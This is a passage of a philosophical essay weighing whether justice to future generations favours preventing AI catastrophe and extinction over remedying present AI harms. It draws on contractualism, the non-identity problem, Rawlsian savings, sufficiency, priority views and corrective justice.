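Their own reply uses Parfit's view that existing can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. Finneron-Burns equates a person's interests with avoiding burdens, but receiving benefits serves those interests too. They consider the outcome in which the person lives and is glad to, and count that person's reasons against any principle that would have prevented that outcome, so nobody has to imagine a non-existent person lodging a complaint.

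They argue for this in much the same way as Parfit did with the case of Sam. They suspect Finneron-Burns would agree that creating a miserable person wrongs that person. If it does, a contractualist cannot dismiss a benefit merely because it comes from being brought into existence.

The comparison shows that contractualists may count the good of existing, but it does not identify anyone who could complain if humanity dies out. A person with a miserable life exists in the outcome they have cause to complain about. A person who would have had a good life exists only if humanity survives, and then has nothing to complain about. Extinction would be regrettable, but that person would not exist to suffer it. The two cases therefore differ in the respect that matters to the No Complainants Claim, so a contractualist who treats them differently is not being arbitrary. Beard and Kaczmarek concede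 that none of their arguments could force a contractualist to change sides, and they consider it legitimate to deny that possible people have claims.

They also allow that claims to exist may be weaker than other claims. A contractualist could hold that even the huge benefit of a whole good life should give way to a smaller benefit for someone who already exists. This helps them avoid paralysis, but it greatly weakens the future-generations argument. Since contractualists do not let people pool their objections, a trillion weak claims to exist would not outweigh one strong claim from a living person. Future people would then have a claim of justice against extinction, but it might well rank behind the claim of someone an automated system has wrongly cut off from benefits.

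### McMahan and Roberts on the happy people who never exist

The same disagreement appears in recent work outside contractualism. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, thinks that human extinction would be "the worst of all practically possible events, or outcomes", and that this is partly because of the people who would never live. Melinda Roberts, of The College of New Jersey, does not share this judgement. In the conference draft *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), Roberts examines whether McMahan can justify it.

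McMahan begins with Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that would make life as good as possible for everyone now alive but would also make them all infertile. Roberts supposes that without the pill, each existing person has a life at level 8 and a great many later people have lives at level 10. With it, each existing person rises to level 10 and nobody comes afterwards. Every existing person gains, so anyone who thinks that taking the pill makes things worse must be thinking of the people who would not be born.

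To explain how those people could make the difference, McMahan holds that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and not just as contributions to a total, that they matter even in outcomes where they never exist, and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. Roberts accepts all of this and goes further on the last point, since she thinks that existing can be *better* for a person than never existing, which McMahan denies.

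Roberts argues that McMahan's conclusion still does not follow, because a person can matter without all of their losses mattering. McMahan also needs the claim that missing out on existence counts against an outcome in roughly the way an ordinary loss does. Roberts offers a rival principle, the loss distinction thesis, which holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. The loss to a child hit by a car therefore counts, but when a couple never conceive a child who would have been happy, the loss does not count, even if there is a sense in which it is a loss to that child. Roberts thinks this fits what most people believe, which is that people need not have children but must try to make things go well for any they do have.

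The thesis supports a familiar asymmetry, on which there is a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy people just because they would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expressed the second half by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". McMahan named the asymmetry decades ago and has questioned it ever since. He returned to it in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), a comment on Christopher Belshaw's defence of the asymmetry.

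McMahan argues against the asymmetry, in part, by saying that if a child's future misery is a reason not to create the child, a child's future happiness should be a reason to create the child. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the outcome where the misery occurs, while the happy child never exists in the outcome where the happiness is lost. Insisting that this difference is irrelevant would assume what McMahan has to prove.

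McMahan's other argument is harder to answer. He imagines that people could settle a distant planet, where a great many of their descendants would have good lives and a much smaller number would certainly have bad ones. If the bad lives count against settling the planet and the good lives don't count for it, settling it seems wrong. But McMahan thinks people would be required to settle it, and Roberts agrees that it must at least be permissible.

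Roberts defends settlement by considering each possible settler separately. Each is much more likely to have a good life than a bad one. A parent may take that kind of gamble for an existing child whose life would otherwise stay at level zero, so people may take it for a possible settler too. This makes settlement permissible without letting some settlers' happiness compensate for the misery of others. But Roberts accepts that an outcome in which some settlers turn out to be miserable is worse than one in which nobody went. The same reasoning implies that it is permissible for humanity to continue, even though some future lives will certainly be miserable. If nothing else is at stake, that misery makes the world in which humanity continues worse than the one in which it stops. Many people will find this as hard to accept as any of McMahan's views.

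A compromise would count the losses of people who never exist, but at a discount. Roberts asks its supporters to name the rate. Suppose a parent lets a two-year-old's well-being fall from 10 to zero, and then has twenty more children, all happy. Hardly anyone thinks the new children make up for the first child's loss, and Roberts doubts that any larger number would. McMahan acknowledges a dilemma for his own position. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

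A defender of work on AI catastrophe can partly answer McMahan's dilemma. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that people resist a duty to have children at least partly because they think would-be parents should be free to decide for themselves. That freedom does not entitle a company to risk everyone's extinction, so the duty to prevent extinction could be much stronger than the duty to have children, even if both rest on the same benefit to future people. This reply works only if that benefit counts, and Roberts's thesis that it does not remains unrefuted. McMahan's view could support a claim of justice for future people because it holds that they matter for their own sakes, whereas on Roberts's view they have no such claim against extinction.

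### Whether extinction would wrong the dead

Someone who accepts the No Complainants Claim might look for complainants among people who have already lived. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even if all of humanity agreed to die out, doing so would wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

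Kaczmarek and Beard begin with a smaller case. Jeff needs a liver transplant, and Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives him part of his own liver and loses ten years of life as a result. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Kaczmarek and Beard think Jeff has wronged Michael. Their general principle is that when someone goes beyond the call of duty and makes a great sacrifice so that another person can achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs the giver by failing to pursue that good.

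Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that existence can benefit people. She also doubted that there need be any breach of trust. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would set up a college fund for their children, and they bought a new kitchen instead, she would not say they had betrayed her trust, because they had never agreed to her plan.

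Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray a kind of trust, though they may have a good enough excuse. Making a sacrifice worthwhile is a matter of degree, so there need be no point at which the obligation is fully met. On the benefit of existing, they ask why people now alive are grateful to those who averted a nuclear war, such as Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed military orders during a false alarm. Many of these people would never have been born if the war had happened, so Petrov did not make them better off. If their gratitude makes sense, he still seems to have done something good for them. Kaczmarek and Beard add that possible people have no claim under their argument. The good lives matter to the argument only because they would make past sacrifices more worthwhile, and the duty holds "solely for the sake of the past people".

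If the dead can be victims, this is a claim of justice with identifiable claimants, but they are the dead rather than future people. An argument meant for those without a voice would then be made on behalf of soldiers, campaigners and ancestors who had one. It would also leave out many of the dead, since people enslaved or starved by others did not choose to sacrifice anything for posterity. Kaczmarek and Beard also accept that benefactors cannot oblige anyone to give up more than the benefactors themselves gave up.

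The principle also applies to losses other than extinction. Past generations made sacrifices for the right to vote, safe workplaces and equal treatment under the law. A society that let automated systems erode those gains would squander those sacrifices too, so a critic concerned with present AI harms could appeal to the same principle. Which waste is worse would depend on how much good is lost in each case, so the argument would again depend on the value of future lives.

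### Reasons to continue that nobody can claim as their due

Many people think extinction would be terrible for reasons that do not depend on it having a victim. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that it would be a shame if humanity died out before finishing some of its long endeavours. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but discovered relativity and quantum mechanics only about a century ago and decoded their genome only about twenty years ago. On Knutzen's account, extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off this kind of development in its early stages.

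Knutzen argues that justice gives people reasons to make institutions fair *if* humanity continues, but no reason to make humanity continue. Feeding the hungry may be more important than sending another probe into space, but nobody would keep the species going in order to have hungry people to feed. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, however, might be a reason to carry on. By the same reasoning, Knutzen is unconvinced that humanity should survive in order to make amends for old injustices, as Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, has suggested.

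Someone who believes that possible people have claims to exist will reject Knutzen's line, since on that view failing to create them could be an injustice. Knutzen does not rule out that creating a happy person benefits that person and gives others a weak reason to create them. The line therefore cannot settle whether possible people have claims to exist, but it explains how someone can think extinction dreadful without thinking it unjust to those who would have lived.

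Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, prefers to ground the case for ensuring that humanity lasts in its final value rather than in maximising the number of happy lives. Humanity has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and Frick holds that trying to sustain it is the right response to that kind of value. This value does not come from mere duration. Frick imagines a world in which every generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next one is born. The species survives, but without traditions, a sense of its history or relationships between parents and children, so much of what seems valuable about humanity is missing.

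Frick can therefore be neutral about adding happy people and still oppose extinction. He supports this neutrality with an observation from the economist and philosopher John Broome. When officials decide whether to make a road safer, they count the people it would save and ignore the descendants those people would have, even though the descendants' combined well-being would usually be much greater. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that officials also ignore descendants with bad lives, which neutrality about happy people does not explain. They think a better explanation is that nobody can predict how those lives will go. Planners do count people not yet born when a policy aims to help them, as research into inherited disease does.

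The reply weakens Frick's evidence for neutrality but does not challenge the value of humanity, on which Beard and Kaczmarek say they broadly agree with him. Still, this value gives everyone a reason to prevent extinction without giving any future person a claim. Frick also does not claim that the loss grows with each life that fails to occur, so his view cannot supply the enormous numbers on which the third premise relies.

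Total utilitarianism does use those numbers. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon, even if humanity survives. The difference is that others will outlive them. On a total view, that matters so much because each later life worth living adds to total well-being, and the ten-billionth adds as much as the first. Extinction is bad on this view because the total is smaller than it could have been, even if there is no victim. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called ending humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

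This is probably the most powerful reason for preventing extinction, if the future would be good on balance. Mogensen notes that even Parfit, who leaned towards optimism, said only that our descendants *might* make the future very good, while others expect so much human or animal suffering that they doubt whether extinction would be regrettable. The total also includes every being whose interests matter morally, so if AI systems outlived humanity and had excellent lives, their world might be better, on a total view, than one in which humans survived. Frick's reason is less vulnerable to this problem, because something of value would be lost however well the AI systems lived.

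The total view's reason to prevent extinction, like Frick's, is not a claim of justice, and the vote by guardian angels showed that it does not depend on anyone being excluded. A defender can still use this reason to argue for putting AI catastrophe first. But the critic who began from justice has not accepted it, so the charge of inconsistency no longer applies.

### When people survive to suffer

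An AI catastrophe could instead leave humanity alive but ruin its prospects, and future people would then suffer the consequences. The table compares four outcomes. "Later generations" means people not yet conceived when the catastrophe begins, and "worth living" means better overall than nothing.

| Outcome | Who exists to complain | Does the non-identity problem weaken the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
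| Painless extinction, in which the last generation lives out its natural span | Members of the last generation who wanted successors or find the end distressing; nobody if all of them are content; perhaps the dead | No, because there are no later generations. People who would have lived have no complaint unless missing out on existence can wrong them |
| Violent extinction | Everyone alive when it strikes | Not for the people it kills. People who would have lived are in the same position as under painless extinction |
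| Collapse with survivors | The injured and bereaved, then everyone born into the ruins | Not for people already alive. For later generations, yes, if their lives are worth living |
| Permanently oppressive order | People alive when it begins, then all its later subjects | Not for people already alive. For later subjects, yes, if their lives are worth living, but only for complaints against those who let the order arise |

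Violence makes extinction much worse for the living, but it makes no difference to the position of anyone who would have come later. It gives eight billion people a complaint, and these people are all alive now. Whether extinction wrongs future people is a separate question from how much the claims of the living can justify.

Unlike extinction, collapse and oppression leave future people who could complain. Even the asymmetry, which does so little for future people in the case of extinction, supports some of their complaints here. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* describes a person-affecting view on which the suffering in possible people's lives can create a moral requirement not to bring them into existence, while their happiness creates no requirement to do so. Suppose a collapse left its survivors' great-grandchildren with lives so full of hunger and disease that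 they were worse than no life at all. On this view, the great-grandchildren would have a serious complaint, even though they would never have existed without the collapse. Even Tännsjö allows that people with such lives would have reason to protest.

Most people born after a collapse would probably have lives worth living, as most people did through centuries of poverty and illness. Their complaint about the collapse is less secure, because without it different people would have been born instead. Depending on how one answers the non-identity problem, the complaint may keep all, some or none of its weight. But even someone who discounts it heavily is discounting the hardship of a person who exists and can describe it.

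The non-identity problem has less force under a permanently oppressive order than it first seems. Suppose a woman is born sixty years into a regime whose AI systems monitor her conversations and bar her from most work. She owes her existence to events that include the regime's rise, so she may have trouble complaining that it ever came to power. But she can complain that it is still in power, because if the rulers stopped watching her tomorrow, she would be the same person with a better life. Roberts's principles also allow for this complaint. On her view, one outcome can be worse than another only if someone exists in it for whom some available alternative would have been better, and that alternative need not be the other outcome being compared.

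A complaint against the rulers of the 2080s does not by itself give anyone a duty in the 2020s. But some present decisions resemble Tännsjö's can of poisoned food, which harms whoever opens it without having changed who was born. Engineers who build a system for enforcing laws can include or omit a way for later citizens to shut it down. Their choice need not affect who meets whom or when they have children until someone tries to shut the system down. If the woman tries and fails because the engineers omitted the mechanism, they have made her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and they cannot use the non-identity problem as a defence.

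The third premise is therefore easier to defend for outcomes that people survive. A defender who applies it to an oppressive order needs to claim only that people who exist and suffer can complain about the suffering and about those who could have prevented it, which critics of present AI harms already believe. Applying it to extinction also requires showing that a person can be wronged by never existing, which contractualists may reject and Roberts does reject.

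The share of the cost that falls on future people also depends on how long the damage lasts. People alive during a collapse would bear most of the harm if survivors rebuilt within a generation, but if an oppressive order lasted for a thousand years, nearly all its victims would be people not yet born. A defender whose argument relies on oppression must therefore show that AI could make it last that long, and that work done now would make this less likely. Evidence about the risk of extinction does not establish either point.

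## Which demands of justice reach future people

Critics who call it unjust to prioritise preventing AI catastrophe may have different demands in mind. Some want everyone to have enough, or want the worst off to be helped first. Others want repair for people who have been wronged. The future-generations argument assumes that such demands, applied consistently, favour people who do not yet exist. But consistency only requires treating like cases alike, and some principles put the living poor first even when applied to everyone who will ever live.

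One way to compare them is to imagine a government that can afford only one of two projects. An anti-poverty project would raise 100 million poor people now alive from 20 to 30 on a welfare scale where 0 marks a life with equal amounts of good and bad. A safety project would raise the chance that a later generation exists by one percentage point, and members of that generation would have a welfare level of 90. In this example, extinction would come only after everyone now alive had died, so the living gain nothing from the safety project.

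### What each generation should save

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most later work on justice, asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. One of his answers was the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. It is an obvious principle for a critic of present AI harms to cite. Rawls declined to extend it across time, though a defender of future people might expect him to.

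*Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio 2024) explains why the difference principle does not suit saving between generations. The principle rests on reciprocity, so the better off may gain only if the worse off gain too. Saving cannot meet that condition because people today can build a railway for the next century, but people then can send nothing back. A rule that protects the poorest generation would forbid saving altogether. In Picchio's figures, every generation lives at level 2 if nobody saves. If they save, the first generation lives at 1, the next at 3 and all later ones at 5. Since the poorest generation is better off at 2 than at 1, the rule would keep every generation at 2.

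Rawls therefore added a just savings principle. Each generation should save at the rate it would want earlier generations to have followed, with poor societies saving less than rich ones. Net saving can stop once just institutions are firmly established. Later generations must maintain those institutions and their material base, but they do not owe their successors a higher standard of living than their own.

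Picchio objects that the people choosing this principle might turn out to belong to the first generation, which saves and gets nothing in return. He argues that they should take the gamble because the possible gain is large and the possible loss is bearable. But he argues that they would then choose a more demanding principle requiring continual growth, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

The just savings principle gives the future-generations argument some support. On Picchio's reading, Rawls puts basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, then saving, and then the difference principle. Securing just institutions for later generations thus takes precedence over raising the incomes of today's least advantaged. If AI could bring about a permanent tyranny, preventing that would be part of preserving those institutions. But addressing many of AI's present harms ranks higher still, because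 biased hiring software denies people fair opportunity and surveillance can violate their basic liberties. Only present harms that consist of lower income or wealth would rank below saving.

The principle doesn't address whether later people should exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that Rawls mostly assumed a constant number of future people. The people choosing his principles also know that they belong to some generation, so none of them has to worry about never existing. In the invented budget, the principle sets what the government must leave to the later generation if there is one, but not whether the government should make that generation more likely to exist.

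Rawls's critics have asked whether he could consistently use different principles within and between generations. Steven Wall, in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle*, argues that the just savings principle and the difference principle are in tension, and that the basis for saving gives us reason to replace the difference principle with something less egalitarian. If large benefits to richer people later can justify a sacrifice by poorer people now, similar benefits to richer people alive today might justify one too. Applying the same reasoning in both cases would weaken the protection of the least advantaged today. Picchio replies that the two cases are only superficially alike, because the difference principle depends on reciprocity. Daniel Attas, in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009), instead treats just savings as a clause within the difference principle, and argues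 that Rawls's choosers can model a mutual relationship between generations even though none exists in reality.

### Enough for everyone

Sufficientarians hold that justice is mainly about ensuring that people have enough. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as most plausible, people have a priority claim to reach a threshold, and reasons to benefit them weaken once they pass it. One way to set the threshold is by basic needs, such as food, without which anyone suffers serious damage. People have the same basic needs wherever and whenever they live, so a hungry child in 2100 and a hungry child today have claims with the same basis.

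If 25 counts as enough, the anti-poverty project brings 100 million people above the threshold. The safety project helps no one below the threshold, because the later generation would live far above it. If the threshold is 50, the poor remain below it even after the anti-poverty project, but they are still the only people in the example with an unmet claim.

Sufficiency gives future people a stronger claim when a catastrophe leaves survivors. On a threshold conception of harm, causing someone to live below the threshold harms them, even if they would otherwise never have existed. People born below the threshold after a collapse could therefore complain about the collapse even if their lives were worth living, so this conception avoids the non-identity problem. A critic who demands that an AI-driven welfare system leave nobody destitute would have to take these people's destitution seriously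 too.

However, sufficiency gives little reason to create people whose lives would go well. The encyclopedia entry accepts a version of the asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones, and concludes that sufficiency may provide no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to an empty one. It looks for such a reason elsewhere, for example in respect for what earlier generations handed down.

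Careless wording can obscure this result. Some sufficientarians aim to get as many people as possible above the threshold, which, taken literally, gives credit for creating people who start out above it. With the threshold at 25, each poor person helped counts as one and each later person counts as one hundredth because of the probability, so the safety project wins if the later generation has more than 10 billion members. With the threshold at 50, the anti-poverty project lifts nobody above it, so the safety project wins whatever the size of the later generation. Aiming to leave as few people as possible *below* the threshold gives no credit for creating people, and is probably closer to what most people mean by making sure that everyone has enough.

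### Priority to the worst off

On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though its size and the number of recipients also matter. Someone at a welfare level of 20 is much worse off than someone at 90, so the view seems to favour the living poor. But the safety project would make future people more likely to exist, rather than raise their welfare from 80 to 90. Whether the view favours the living poor therefore depends on how well off we take people to be if they never exist.

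If never existing is not a condition anyone is in, the safety project benefits nobody in the relevant sense, and the living poor come first. But if it counts as a welfare level of 0, the people who might never exist are worse off than the poor, and the project could raise the welfare of each by 90.

The priority view does not specify how much extra weight to give the worse off. A simple method is to add up the square roots of people's welfare levels, so that the same gain counts for more at a lower level. Raising one person from 20 to 30 then adds about 1.0 (5.5 minus 4.5). A life at 90 adds about 9.5, so making such a life one percentage point more likely adds about 0.095. Using fourth roots instead gives stronger priority to the worse off. The table shows how many later people there must be for each poor person for the safety project to add more to the total.

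| Rule | Value of helping one poor person | Value of the safety project per later person | Later people needed per poor person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up welfare, counting new lives in full | 10 | 0.9 | More than 11.1 |
| Moderate priority (square root), never existing counted as 0 | 1.005 | 0.095 | More than 10.6 |
| Strong priority (fourth root), never existing counted as 0 | 0.226 | 0.031 | More than 7.3 |
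| Absolute priority to the worst off, never existing counted as 0 | Gives way to any benefit for the worst off | Comes first | Any number |
| Any degree of priority, never existing not counted as a condition | Positive | 0 | No number is enough |

Adding up welfare does not always favor the same side. If the anti-poverty project reaches 100 million people, the safety project needs a later generation of just over 1.1 billion to produce more welfare. A generation as large as the present one would far exceed that, and counting all later generations would make the margin enormous. Schmidt and Barrett's *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 trillion future people even if humanity never leaves Earth. But if the anti-poverty project could reach 5.6 billion people for the same money, the later generation would have to number more than 62 billion.

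If never existing does count as 0, giving more priority to the worse off helps the safety project. But this result is unwelcome, because the worst-off people would then be those who never exist, and we could imagine any number of them. Under absolute priority, creating happy people would always come before feeding hungry people, which few who care about the worst off can have intended.

Giving priority to the worst off supports future people more readily if a catastrophe would leave them alive but with a welfare level of, say, 10. Their claims would then gain weight because they would be worse off than the poor in the example, though any justified discount for uncertainty would still apply. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge that overriding priority for the worst off could conflict with longtermism if future people will be richer than the living. They reply that any plausible egalitarian view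 lets a large enough gain in total welfare sometimes outweigh the interests of the worst off. That may be right, but the case for future people would then rest on total welfare, despite the priority view.

### Rich states that save for their descendants

Finneron-Burns applies all these standards to a real fund in a paper in Roussos and Bowman's collection. She assumes that people matter equally wherever and whenever they live, as the future-generations argument requires, and concludes that today's poor should come first.

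Her example is Norway, which set up a fund in 1990 to invest its surplus oil and gas revenue for later generations. By early 2021 the fund held more than $1.3 trillion, or just under $250,000 for each citizen. By her figures, four fifths of the world's people live on $10 a day or less. Keeping the money for future Norwegians widens the gap between rich and poor, whereas spending it on the global poor narrows it. Even without the fund, future Norwegians will probably be at least as well off as present ones, so they will have enough and will not be the worst off.

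Adding up welfare does not clearly favour future Norwegians over today's poor, even if many generations of Norwegians are still to come. Finneron-Burns counts 5.6 billion poor people and 5.3 million Norwegians, and estimates that at least 900 years would pass before future Norwegians outnumbered the present poor. The same sum of money also does more good for the poor, since it might pay for a secure home for one of them or an extra television for a rich Norwegian.

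She considers several ways to defend the fund. Norwegians might claim a right to favour their compatriots, but even the philosopher David Miller, who defends national partiality, thinks that a country whose people have their basic needs met still has a responsibility towards outsiders who do not. They might compare the fund to a parent's bequest, but few Norwegians have a personal tie to it like a farmer's to a family farm. The political theorist Chris Armstrong also questions whether all the money is theirs to give, since Norway's claim to the full value of the oil under its territory is weak.

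Finneron-Burns therefore gives a clear counterexample to the general claim that justice, applied consistently, favours future people. Her argument is an objection to present spending that would mainly make rich descendants richer, which could include some subsidies for AI development. It is a weaker objection to preventing catastrophe, because she assumes that the later Norwegians will exist and that living standards will not fall, and an AI catastrophe could make either assumption false. Preventing extinction would also benefit people beyond one small, rich nation. If the comparison included everyone who might live over the next 900 years, future people might have the advantage in numbers.

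### Repair for wrongs

Critics of present AI harms often want redress as well as help. For example, someone whose benefits were wrongly cut off by an automated system wants the authorities to correct that wrong. Göran Duus-Otterström and Edward Page, also in Roussos and Bowman's collection, ask whether victims of injustice should take priority over people who suffer the same harm through bad luck.

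In an example from Duus-Otterström and Page, a man who hates the noise of a motorcycle puts a branch in the road, and the rider, Victim, breaks a leg. A freak gust of wind blows another branch into the path of a different rider, Hapless, who suffers the same injury. A bystander must decide whom to help first. Duus-Otterström and Page would choose Victim because an uncorrected wrong makes the world worse, apart from its effect on anyone's well-being, and helping Victim partly corrects it. They reject three other reasons for this choice, arguing that victims of wrongdoing do not always suffer more, that helping them afterwards does not reliably deter future wrongs, and that a stranger's help does not remove the moral stain on the wrongdoer.

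This reason can be outweighed. If Victim had only a sprained ankle and Hapless were badly injured, Hapless should come first. In the invented budget, this reason strengthens the case for the anti-poverty project if the poor are poor because an agency wrongly stopped their benefits, but not if they are poor because their crops failed in a drought. The later generation has suffered nothing that needs repair. Wrongdoers also have the primary duty to repair what they have done, so a government that can make a company compensate its victims might be free to spend its own money elsewhere.

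A catastrophe caused by reckless AI development would be an injustice. Duus-Otterström and Page define unjust harm as harm caused by wrongdoing and unlucky harm as harm that is nobody's fault, with no category in between. If a company trained a system that it knew might escape control, and the system then killed people, their deaths would be unjust. Companies that have publicly warned that their technology might destroy humanity, as the plaintiffs in the November lawsuit point out, would struggle to plead ignorance. A disaster that happened despite everyone's reasonable care would be unlucky.

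Duus-Otterström and Page regard a reckless harm as less wrong than a similar harm done on purpose. They give no formula for how much larger the reckless harm must be to become the graver wrong, though the death of everyone alive would probably be large enough. Some present AI harms have no clearer claim of justice. Hiring software may reproduce old patterns of discrimination without anyone being culpable, and Duus-Otterström and Page leave open whether harm from such structural injustice should count as unjust or unlucky.

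The stronger argument for putting present victims first is that repair requires a past wrong and someone left to receive the remedy. Nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe that has not occurred, and after extinction there would be nobody to give or receive compensation. Extinction would therefore be a terrible wrong that could never be corrected, which is a reason to prevent it. But its victims would be the people it killed, unless a person can also be wronged by never existing.

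A critic who relies on this argument must accept that correcting wrongs is valuable apart from anyone's well-being, and so cannot dismiss the loss of humanity merely because that loss is impersonal.

Corrective justice also reaches later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which failing to repair an old wrong can be a new wrong to someone born since. Suppose an agency wrongly stops a family's benefits and never restores them, and a child born two years later grows up poor. Even if she would not have been born without the original error, she can complain that the agency never resumed the payments. So concern for future people can be a reason to repair present AI harms quickly.

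### How far justice and longtermism agree

Schmidt and Barrett argue that justice and longtermism conflict less than they seem, at least in the design of institutions. Preparing for pandemics protects distant generations, but it also prevents deaths and poverty that fall mostly on disadvantaged people today. Work on AI safety might likewise reduce algorithmic discrimination. Institutions that are just may also serve the future better, because people who profit from unequal power tend to block reforms. Schmidt and Barrett call these empirical points speculative. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that most measures against catastrophic risk can compete under the ordinary cost-benefit standards of rich countries, even if one counts only people now alive.

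If they are right, few real budgets resemble the hypothetical one, since a real safety project would also protect the living poor. That helps the case for doing both kinds of work. But it justifies safety work largely by its benefits to living people, so it gives no reason to think that the claims of future people come first.

They also suggest that justice may require more than giving particular people what they are owed. Suppose that pressing a button would end injustice in a faraway country. Most people would think they ought to press it, even if they had no special duty to anyone there. If there is a general duty to promote justice, most of the justice we could promote may lie in the future, because that is when most people will live.

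Schmidt and Barrett see a problem with extending this duty to extinction. If it is a duty to reduce injustice, extinction would fulfil it completely, since there can be no injustice without people. If it is a duty to produce as much justice as possible, a large country would be more just than an equally fair small one because more people lived there. Both conclusions seem wrong, and Schmidt and Barrett say the subject needs more work.

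Duties owed to particular people extend less far into the future. Some philosophers think people owe each other equal shares only if they live under the same coercive institutions or cooperate for mutual benefit, and these ties weaken as generations grow further apart. Others think the living owe future people at least a decent minimum, provided those people will exist. Extinction would leave that condition unmet, and Schmidt and Barrett ask, "To whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?" They do not answer the question, and they accept that the tension between justice and the longtermist priority of avoiding extinction may remain here.

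One longtermist argument they discuss appeals to the size of the stakes, so it doesn't depend on how this question is answered. Most people accept that in a war or a natural disaster, saving many lives can override other moral considerations. The long-term future might contain trillions of lives, so the good at stake there might override considerations of justice too. Like the total view's case against extinction, this is a reason to choose the safety project but not a claim of justice.

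## How strong a claim is when the harm is uncertain

If future people have claims of justice against the living, each claim belongs to one person, so its strength depends on what that person stands to gain or lose, however many others are in the same position. People now alive can rarely do much for any particular person in the distant future. They can shift the odds a little, which may be worth a great deal in total but very little to each person it helps.

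Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that most work on behalf of distant generations rests on very weak claims. She uses Scanlon's contractualism, in which people can object only on their own behalf and their small objections can't be added up into a large one. If we can either spare a hundred people a headache or save someone else's life, we compare the death with each headache separately. The death is worse than any one headache, so we should save the life.

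Curran sets aside two of the usual difficulties with future people's claims. She assumes that future people can complain about their well-being just as living people can, so the non-identity problem does not arise. She also holds the size of the future population fixed, so her argument does not depend on whether being brought into existence can benefit anyone. Someone who rejects everything that Tännsjö, Finneron-Burns and Roberts say about people who may never exist still has to answer her argument. However, the second assumption limits her cases to people who die early, rather than people who are never born.

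### A pill for a hundred million people

In Curran's main case, 100 million people each have a one in 20,000 chance of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk for all of them. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is 99.999% certain to cure him. There is enough money to give everyone the pill or to treat Arthur, but not both. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average. Work on catastrophic risk resembles the pill, because it may do a great deal of good in total while improving each person's prospects only slightly.

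Contractualists disagree about how to assess a complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. Some judge it *ex ante*, by comparing each person's prospects under the available options when the decision is made. Others judge it *ex post*, by looking at the harms that would actually occur, whoever suffers them.

Ex ante and ex post judgments conflict in another of Curran's cases. A million people are at risk from a fatal disease, and exactly one of them will die without treatment, but no test can identify that person. Giving everyone a pill would prevent the death but make them all nauseous. For each patient, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of the disease, though far better than the disease itself. Ex ante, every patient is worse off taking the pill, so all million have a complaint against handing it out and nobody has a complaint against withholding it. Ex post, one person's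 complaint of death outweighs each of the million complaints of nausea, so everyone should get the pill. Curran thinks both ways of judging capture something important.

On the ex ante view, Arthur should get the treatment because he faces almost certain death, while each of the others faces a one-in-20,000 chance of it. Contractualists may not add those chances together, so increasing the group to ten billion people would make no difference.

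The ex post view seems to favour the pill. If people's risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without it, each with a complaint as serious as Arthur's. Contractualists can side with the larger group when complaints are equally serious, because that does not require adding small complaints into a large one. A defender of future people might hope to argue the same way, pointing to the many people a safety programme would save, whoever they turn out to be.

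### When one event decides everyone's fate

Curran replies that in a catastrophe, unlike with this disease, the same event settles everyone's fate. An asteroid either hits or misses, and an AI system either escapes control or does not. She therefore changes the case so that the 0.005% is a single chance that all 100 million people die. The expected number of deaths is still 5,000, but either everyone dies or, in 19,999 cases out of 20,000, nobody does.

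All 100 million people then have a complaint, rather than 5,000 having one at full strength. Because the pill changes the chance of death by only 0.005 percentage points, Curran discounts each complaint by 99.995%, which leaves it as weak as the ex ante complaint.

| | Claims to the pill, judged ex ante | Claims to the pill, judged ex post | Who wins without adding claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 100 million, each 1/20,000 as strong as a claim against certain death | Equivalent to about 5,000 claims against certain death | Arthur ex ante, the group ex post |
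| One shared risk | 100 million, each 1/20,000 as strong | 100 million, each 1/20,000 as strong | Arthur on both |

The discount depends on how much an action changes the probability of harm, which can differ from how probable the harm is. Future people have only weak claims to a programme that would barely reduce the chance of a catastrophe, even if that catastrophe is very likely. Eliminating a risk that was tiny to begin with also does little for anyone. Curran counts this as an advantage because it resolves "Pascal's mugging", the puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money.

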